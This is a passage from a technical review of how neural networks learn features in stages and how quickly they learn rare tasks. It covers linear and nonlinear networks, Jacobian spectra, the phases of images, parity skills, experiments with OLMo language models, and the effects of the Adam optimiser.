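If a dataset has eight items, each with its own input, as in the model of animals and plants by Saxe and colleagues, the input pattern that all items share has a variance of 1/8. Adding a bias, which acts as a constant input, raises this variance to 9/8, triples the pattern's covariance with the average output, and leaves the other modes unchanged. A two-layer network with small starting weights therefore learns the average output in about a third of the time it would need without the bias, even if the bias starts at zero.

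Rubruck and colleagues prove that the average answer has the largest covariance of all modes if the constant pattern is a mode of both the inputs and the outputs, and every pair of examples has positive similarity in both. With a bias in the output layer, the network learns the average answer even faster, because the small weights of the other layers don't reduce the bias's gradient.

Convolutional networks without bias terms also went through this phase. Images from different classes resemble one another, and the pattern they share acts as the constant input. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that images from different classes no longer overlapped. Networks without bias terms did not move towards the average answer first when trained on these images.

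People made a similar mistake. Volunteers spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets, and early on they too often chose the plants that were correct for many planets. A second group did the same. Linear networks without bias terms don't show this pattern, but the experiment can't show whether people have something like a bias term or were responding to similarities between the planets.

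### What replaces a direction

A linear network learns in stages because each mode has its own direction, and the strongest direction grows first. A nonlinear network has no such directions to count, so Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose counting units instead in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (filter) in a convolutional layer or an attention head in a transformer. By this measure, a function is simple if a network with few units could compute it.

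The argument begins with a network that has one hidden neuron and has been trained until every slope of the loss is zero. Suppose we replace the neuron with two copies that have the same input weights and split the original output weight, say 30 per cent and 70 per cent. The larger network computes the same function, and all its slopes are still zero. But it usually isn't at a minimum, because giving the two neurons different input weights could lower the loss. It is then at a saddle, where the slopes are zero but the loss falls in some directions. Every wide network therefore contains saddles that correspond to the best solutions of narrower ones.

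Gradient flow can also keep a wide network effectively narrow for a while. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In a ReLU network, neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear network any linear relation between neurons persists. If training leaves one saddle along a path where only one new unit becomes active, it approaches the saddle of a network with one more unit. The loss plateaus near each saddle and drops quickly between them.

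Zhang and colleagues prove that these saddles and relations exist for general architectures, but they explain why training should follow such a path for only two kinds of two-layer network.

| Network | What a simpler solution has less of | What separates the stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, fully connected | Rank | Different covariances in the data |
| Linear, convolutional | Kernels | Different covariances in the data |
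| ReLU, fully connected | Kinks in the learned function | Stages seen in simulations |
| Attention without the softmax step | Attention heads | Different starting weights |

The familiar explanation for the linear networks is that modes with larger covariances grow faster. The stages overlap when the covariances are close. For example, if the weights start at about 0.001 and the second covariance is 90 per cent of the first, the weights along the second mode are already around 0.5 when those along the first reach 1.

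In attention without softmax (the step that normally turns attention scores into shares), a unit's growth depends on its own size more steeply. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

Two heads that start at 0.01 and 0.008 are almost equal, but when the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second is still below 0.04. The heads become active one at a time because of small random differences between them, even if all the patterns in the data are equally strong.

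Zhang and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations. Making all covariances equal removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units hardly affected the linear network but sped up learning in the attention model, because the largest starting weights lie closer together when there are more heads. Stage-like learning is therefore weak evidence for a frequency bias. The data, the starting weights or the number of units may determine when a plateau ends, and only the data could produce a law in terms of frequency.

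Large random starting weights usually prevent a network from learning in stages. A two-layer tanh network doesn't learn in stages even with small starting weights. It behaves like a linear network at first, because tanh is nearly linear near zero, but its neurons don't stay proportional as they grow, so nothing guides it to the next saddle. Deep networks still have saddles, but the explanation of when a network leaves them is a conjecture supported by simulations.

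### Linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is also linear in a more literal sense. For any one input, each ReLU is either on or off. If the network has no bias terms, its output for that input is a matrix J times the input, with

J = W_L·D_(L−1)·W_(L−1) ··· D₁·W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, or gates, that records which ReLUs are on. J is the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. One might hope that its singular values follow the equation for deep linear networks, in which a mode's growth rate contains the factor u^(2 − 2/L).

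Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, show that the singular values of the Jacobian J follow the equation for linear networks if the gates never change and the layers start in balance. They then try to drop the balance assumption, because ordinary random weights don't satisfy it. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. Haas and colleagues prove that the leading singular values of J grow or shrink exponentially with depth, each at a different rate, so the ratio between neighbouring ones increases without limit. Once the singular values are far enough apart, the leading directions of partial products line up with those of the whole product. The singular values then follow the equation for linear networks, up to an extra factor for each mode.

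The separation is slow in wide networks. By their formula, in a network 128 units wide, each extra layer eventually increases the ratio between the two largest singular values by about 0.4 per cent with all gates open and about 0.8 per cent with half of them closed. Alignment was weak in a two-layer product (0.26 by their measure) but reached 0.84 with 20 layers.

Haas and colleagues also trained a ten-layer network with fixed gates on MNIST. After training, the logarithms of its singular values still changed almost linearly from layer to layer, as the argument requires, and the alignment had become stronger. But they assume, rather than prove, that separation and alignment hold throughout training. Also, in a real ReLU network the gates differ between images and change as the weights change.

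Even if all of this carried over, it would support only the part of the linear theory about a mode's own strength. The initial separation comes from random matrices before training begins, so it can't favour slow waves or common features. The extra factor can also differ between modes, so a mode with a larger covariance needn't grow faster.

### Amplitude before phase

Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Combining the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another gives a picture that looks like a noisy version of the second. Edges appear where the peaks and troughs of many waves line up, which depends on their phases.

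Consider two kinds of stripes, with brightness

sin x + ⅓·sin 3x and sin x − ⅓·sin 3x,

placed at random positions in the image. They contain the same waves with the same amplitudes. The first has broad, flat stripes with steep edges, and the second has narrow peaks. Anyone could tell them apart, but their covariance matrices are identical. The covariance of two pixels is an average over all positions, and this average keeps the squared amplitude of each wave while the phases cancel. A difference first appears in averages of four brightness values multiplied together. The mean fourth power of the brightness, for instance, is 0.38 for the first kind and 0.71 for the second.

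A theory that describes images by their covariance matrix alone therefore cannot account for phase. A deep linear classifier is even more limited because it can use only differences between the average images of the classes. The average image is a uniform grey for both kinds of stripes, so the classifier would learn nothing. It would also learn nothing if the two kinds differed in amplitude, since detecting that requires squaring the pixel values.

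Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, tested whether a nonlinear network first uses the amplitudes or the phases of images. They trained two-layer networks with 30 hidden units to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, using patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They then tested the networks on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the classes. At first the networks did equally well on both, so they were using only amplitudes. Later the networks did worse on the swapped patches, so they had begun to use phases.

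This is an instance of the more general distributional simplicity bias, which Refinetti and colleagues proposed in 2023. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* recounts that a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent first uses the class means, then the class covariances, and finally higher-order statistics. Deep linear networks can model only the earliest part of this sequence.

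Ricci and colleagues also calculated how hard phases are to learn. They trained a single neuron to distinguish random noise from inputs in which one wave had an altered pattern of phases, with all waves equally strong. For inputs with N pixels, stochastic gradient descent fails with far fewer than N³ examples and succeeds with somewhat more than N³. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. The start of training is difficult because the random initial weights have an overlap of only about 1/√N with the relevant wave, and the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, so its slope is tiny.

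Real networks learn phases much faster than this, apparently because natural images have an uneven spectrum. Ricci and colleagues trained networks on textures after setting every amplitude to the same value, which delayed learning considerably. They then gave both classes the natural amplitudes of cotton. The amplitudes still couldn't help distinguish the classes, but learning was much faster than with equal amplitudes. ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, behaved the same way on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

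High variance therefore also helps a network learn information that the variance itself doesn't contain. In a simulation with six strong waves, only one of which carried the signal, the neuron first turned towards all six and later dropped the other five. Ricci and colleagues argue that if the relevant wave is strong enough, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to N. The N³ result for equally strong waves is a theorem, but this one is a conjecture because they didn't calculate the effect of the noise from individual examples.

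Their formula also suggests that learning time grows more steeply with frequency than it would in any linear network. The leading term of the loss contains the square of the relevant wave's variance, λ. Under gradient flow on that term alone, the time to learn the phase would be proportional to 1/λ², or k⁴ for natural images. Ricci and colleagues didn't measure learning times for waves of different frequencies, so this is only what the formula implies if everything else stays equal.

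### Architecture or training

Networks might also be biased toward simple functions for a reason unrelated to training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the functions that untrained networks with random weights compute on a grid of two-dimensional inputs. They measured each function's average frequency, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well a standard algorithm could compress its values. The three measures largely agreed.

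Practically every random ReLU network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made functions simpler, layers that multiply signals together made them more complex, and width had no effect.

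Teney and colleagues conclude that much of the preference others attribute to gradient descent comes from the architecture. They point out that networks trained without gradients can generalize as well as those trained with them. They also found that the complexity of the functions an architecture computes with random weights correlated strongly with the complexity of the functions it learned in training.

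This is a serious objection to explaining good generalization by gradient descent alone, but a weaker one to explaining the learning order, because counting random functions doesn't measure when a network learns them. Whitening the images or switching from gradient descent to Muon changes the order in which a network learns the images, even with the same architecture. A deep linear network computes a linear function whatever its random weights are, yet it still learns its modes one after another.

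For function frequency, the architecture matters more. Teney and colleagues built a network from sine waves that gives all frequencies equal weight, and its random functions looked like white noise. Wang and Gu found that gradient descent learns such waves at the same speed if they are the same size. The k² law on the circle therefore requires both the ReLU, which makes low-frequency waves larger in the kernel, and gradient descent, which learns larger waves faster.

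Teney and colleagues also found that architectures biased toward complex functions can do better on tasks that need them, such as modular arithmetic. The sine-wave network with no bias either way was trainable but practically useless. Transformers with random weights produced low-complexity sequences, and changing their components shifted this bias much as it did in the simpler networks.

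## Transformers and tasks that occur with different frequencies

In linear networks with a separate mode for each feature, learning time is inversely proportional to the frequency p with which the feature occurs. The same relation holds for tasks in nonlinear networks if each task has its own weights and each training example belongs to one task. The average gradient for the weights of a task with frequency p is then p times what it would be if the network trained on that task alone, so under gradient flow the weights follow the same path at p times the speed. Halving p therefore doubles the learning time, whatever the loss, depth or activation functions.

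Transformers, the design behind today's language models, share most of their weights across tasks and are usually trained with the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW. Either the weight sharing or the optimiser could change the exponent.

### Parity skills in a two-layer network

In the multitask sparse parity problem, the data contains separate tasks that share one network. Each example contains a marker for one of several skills and a string of random bits. Each skill consists of determining whether the sum of its own small subset of the bits is odd or even. Skill k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α + 1). A linear function of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because knowing any one bit leaves both answers equally likely.

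Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, approximates the network by

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …,

where gₖ is a ready-made function that solves skill k and is zero on examples of the other skills. The product aₖbₖ follows the S-curve of a two-layer linear network, so the model learns the skills one after another, each in a time proportional to 1/p.

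A real network has to construct the functions gₖ itself. To account for this, Nam trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on a single skill that depended on 3 of 32 bits, and found that it took about 22 times as long as the model. Nam then used the model, with this factor as its only fitted constant, to predict when a network would learn each of five skills with α = 0.6.

| Skill | Share of examples | Relative learning time, linear law | Relative learning time, quadratic law |
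| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 34 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 84 |
| 5 | 5% | 13 | 172 |

The network learned the skills at about the times the linear law predicts. Nam doesn't fit an exponent, but the two laws' predictions for the rarest skill differ by a factor of 13, which would be hard to miss. The network used plain stochastic gradient descent and a squared loss, so this is the cleanest evidence that the linear law can hold when a network has to learn nonlinear features. After a skill appears, the network takes longer to perfect it than the model predicts, because several hidden units contribute to each parity and grow at different rates.

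The loss curve is another check on the linear law. Under that law, after T steps the network has learned roughly the T^(1/(α + 1)) most frequent skills, and the loss from the remaining ones falls as T^(−α/(α + 1)). Michaud and colleagues, who devised the problem, had found the same exponent for a two-layer network. A quadratic law would halve the exponent, from 0.375 to about 0.19 for α = 0.6.

When data is limited rather than training time, the network needs about 800 examples of a skill to learn it. The required dataset size therefore also grows as 1/p, from about 1,350 examples in total for the most common of the five skills to about 18,000 for the rarest.

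A network can also run out of hidden units. Each skill takes about four, so ten units are enough for about two and a half skills. In ten runs with ten units, using Adam, the network always learned the most frequent skill, nearly always the second most frequent, and usually part of the third. In one run it learned the fourth and missed the third, so it doesn't always learn the more frequent skill.

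### Competition for hidden units

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study this shortage in a two-layer linear network. The first layer compresses 1,024 random inputs into N hidden units that all tasks share. Each of the 32 tasks has its own output layer, and every example indicates which task applies. Each task depends on several features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. The jth feature of a task contributes variance λⱼ to the answer, and λⱼ falls as a power of j. If λⱼ falls slowly, the task needs many features and counts as complex.

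Huang and colleagues prove that the best network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utility, which they define as

utility = p·λⱼ.

Suppose the kth task has a frequency proportional to 1/k and λⱼ = 1/j². The second feature of the most common task then reduces the loss as much as the first feature of the fourth task. A network with 32 units could keep the main feature of every task, but it reduces the loss more by using some units for the second, third and later features of the common tasks. A network needs at least 44 units before it keeps any feature of the rarest task.

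Networks trained with AdamW for 100,000 steps matched this prediction closely, and training ten times longer did not recover the tasks they had dropped. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility still predicted which tasks the networks kept, but frequency alone did not.

The reason small networks fail isn't that they never respond to rare examples. Consider a single hidden unit whose direction lies at an angle θ from the feature of a common task and towards the perpendicular feature of a rare one. Each common example turns it one way and each rare example the other. If the frequencies are p and q, θ changes on average at the rate

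dθ/dt = (q − p)·sin 2θ,

so the unit ends up with the common task. Near θ = 0, a run of G common examples multiplies the angle by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With η = 0.001 and G = 1,280, only 8 per cent of what the unit learned from a rare example is left.

In a wider network, the common tasks soon have enough units. Their gradient then shrinks, and Huang and colleagues bound it by a multiple of the square root of the variance that the common tasks still leave unexplained. Once the gradient is small, it erases little of what the network has learned about the rare task between that task's appearances.

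To test this, they withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missing examples into one batch, which kept the task's long-run frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of it and added to it. Whether a narrow network learns a task therefore depends on both p and the spacing of the examples.

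Huang and colleagues don't calculate learning times, but one can get them from the equation for their hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit currently holds a feature of utility μ and could turn towards one of utility pλ. The tangent of its angle grows as

e^(2(pλ − μ)t).

For a free unit, μ = 0 and the learning time is proportional to 1/p, which is the linear law again. For an occupied unit, it is proportional to 1/(pλ − μ), which isn't a power of p. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.067, halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 makes learning take four times as long, as it would under a quadratic law, but at p = 0.05 the network never learns the feature. Over a narrow range of frequencies, competition for units could therefore easily be mistaken for a quadratic bias.

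(This calculation assumes that the output layers adjust instantly. If both layers start small and learn together, a free unit takes a time proportional to 1/(p√λ), so the effect of λ changes but the effect of p doesn't.)

### New tasks in the training of OLMo

After linear networks, the same paper studies OLMo, an open family of language models. Huang and colleagues trained versions with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a sequence consists of two of these tokens and a label for whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, modulo 100. They kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples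 for testing, so a model could pass only by working out the hidden numbering.

The task frequencies ranged from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller models did not. For modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies memorised the training examples and then learned to solve new ones.

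Model size mattered much less for common tasks. With about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same task loss once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the task loss of the smaller models levelled off, one model after another, while that of the larger models kept falling.

The spacing of examples had the same effect as in the linear network. Huang and colleagues supplied the same number of examples either one per batch or in bursts, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps between bursts made almost no difference, but long gaps left the model with a higher task loss.

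They also looked for the interference directly in the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text was almost perpendicular to the task's gradient, with an average cosine similarity near zero and a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the spread 0.09, so ordinary text kept pushing these neurons back and forth along the direction needed to learn the task. This fits the explanation well, though it covers one task and a selected set of neurons.

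In these runs, the relation between task frequency and learning time is neither clearly linear nor clearly quadratic. Each model learned its tasks in order of frequency, which rules out an exponent of zero but not much else. Huang and colleagues did not fit a relation between frequency and learning time. A fit would have to account for the learning rate, which fell along a cosine curve, so that a thousand steps late in training moved the weights less than a thousand early ones. No power law can hold over the whole frequency range for a model that never learns the low-frequency task.

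### Rare rules in hierarchical data

Language also has structure that a list of separate tasks leaves out. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generate data from a simple grammar. A class label expands into a few hidden symbols, each of those expands into a few lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has m possible expansions, called rules. At one level, the rules' frequencies follow a power law, with the kth most common rule having a frequency f proportional to 1/k^(1 + a).

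A network can discover that two groups of tokens come from the same hidden symbol because both groups correlate with the label in the same way. For a rule with frequency f, this correlation is proportional to f, so its square is proportional to f². The square of the random error in estimating it from P examples is proportional to f/P. The network can detect the rule once the signal exceeds the noise, which requires

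P ≈ v·m^(L − 1)/f

examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level. The signal really is quadratic in frequency here, but one power cancels against the noise. A rule that is half as common takes twice as many examples, not four times as many. (This counts distinct training examples, and a network may pass over each of them many times, so it isn't a law for training time.)

For classification, the frequencies determine how the error eventually falls. The error becomes proportional to P^(−a/(1 + a)), the same form as in the parity problem. Deep convolutional networks followed the predicted curves.

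In next-token prediction, by contrast, a power-law distribution of the rules changes the details of the loss curve and its final level, but not the exponent with which the loss approaches that level. The model has to reconstruct the hidden tree one level at a time, and each further level requires m² times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on data with 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol. Their formula gives a loss that falls as P^(−1/3) for this data. The measured loss curves had about this slope for every distribution of rules, from equally common rules to a single rule with all the probability.

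So it may not be possible to infer a language model's frequency bias from the slope of its loss curve, even though the slope is informative for parity skills. Depth in the hierarchy can also delay learning as much as rarity does. With a = 1 and eight rules, the rarest rule at a given level is 64 times rarer than the most common and takes 64 times as much data to learn. If that level is above the lowest, the most common rule one level further up also takes 64 times as much data as the most common rule at that level. Someone who compared the two delayed rules without knowing the grammar couldn't tell whether frequency or depth had caused the delay.

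### Traces in the hidden layers and weights

Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues in 2024 suggest that it is risky to infer the bias from a trained network without measuring when it learned each feature. They trained a small nonlinear network to output four features of a list of binary inputs. Two were easy, each the value of one input, and two were hard, each the parity of several inputs. One feature of each kind was present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent. The network learned all four perfectly, yet the common features accounted for more of the variance in its last hidden layer than equally difficult rare ones.

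Part of this gap comes from the measure. The variance of the features, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for the common ones and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a hidden layer that responded equally strongly to both would still have 2.8 times as much variance from the common features as from the rare ones.

The order in which a network learns features also affects how it represents them. In a related experiment with one easy and one hard feature, the easy one accounted for most of the hidden layer's variance. Teaching the network the hard feature first reduced the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share. Lampinen and colleagues then counted the variance from every pattern among the inputs the hard feature depends on, not only from the feature itself, and the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first. A network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one,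 so measuring only the feature itself underestimates its share of the variance.

Other parts of the design can override both effects. In transformers, features that the model had to produce earlier in its output sequence were stronger in the layers near the output. In residual networks trained on pictures of objects, shape was the strongest feature even though the networks learned it last. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), Adam eventually produced a slight preference for hard features, while plain gradient descent did not.

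The weights might preserve the order better. In a deep linear network with small starting weights, each newly learned mode adds one to the effective rank of the weight matrices. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) extended this idea to attention layers. It analyzes a simplified transformer with diagonal weight matrices and very small starting weights, in which the difference between the current and starting weights gains rank in stages. But such stages can also come from random differences between the starting weights, as in the attention model of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, so rank growth alone isn't evidence of a preference for common tasks.

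More recent measurements on language models look quite different at first sight. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They divided the singular values of each matrix by their sum to isolate the shape of the spectrum. In the smallest model, this shape changed rapidly for about 1,000 steps while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The shape then nearly stopped changing, although the weights kept changing and the loss continued to fall slowly. The same happened with AdamW and with Muon.

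Zhang, Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for why the spectrum might change less as training continues, even if the model keeps learning rarer tasks as separate modes. As the weights grow, a step of a given length changes the normalised spectrum less. The change is of order η/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the size of the matrix. Their proof covers a single attention layer under gradient descent and assumes that the weights keep growing.

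The measure is also insensitive to changes in single modes. If one of 1,000 equal singular values doubles, the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is still 0.9995. A model could therefore learn many rare tasks without a visible change in the measure. The early freeze is compatible with learning in order of frequency, but it isn't evidence for it, because the study did not track individual tasks.

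### What else can change the exponent

Adam alone can produce several different laws. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size (its root mean square).

- If the task makes up the same share p of every batch, the gradient is always proportional to p, and the division removes p completely. The exponent is 0.
- If the task appears in only a share p of the batches, but often enough for the running averages to cover many appearances, the average gradient is proportional to p and its typical size to √p. The steps are then proportional to √p, and the learning time to 1/√p.
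- If the averages fade between appearances, each appearance moves the weight by about the same total amount, and the learning time is proportional to 1/p.

When common tasks use the same weight as a rare task, they determine the typical size of its gradient, and the rare task's contribution is again proportional to p. None of these cases gives an exponent of 2. But the frequencies in the OLMo runs range from a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches, so even a careful fit might find different exponents at the two ends. Sign descent and Muon, which equalise updates more directly, can remove the dependence on p in the simplest cases.

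Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct token. For tasks with separate weights, using this loss changes the shape of the learning curve but not the exponent, because p still multiplies the whole gradient. In a real model, though, the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. Networks tend to learn the average answer first, which for a language model means how common each token is. If the labels of a task are rare words, the model first learns to give them low probability and has to reverse this later.

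Difficulty is easier to control, because the same task can be inserted at different frequencies in separate runs, as Huang and colleagues did. This is a much better comparison than one between common and rare facts in ordinary text, where the rare facts may also be more complicated.

Shared features can raise or lower the exponent. In the parity and synthetic regression experiments, learning a frequent task can't teach the network part of a rare one, because each parity skill has its own examples and the regression tasks share no features. Shared features were a plausible reason for the exponents of about 0.75 in the flow-matching experiments on digits. The tokens in the OLMo tasks also occur in ordinary text with other meanings, so a model could start with representations of them that help or interfere.
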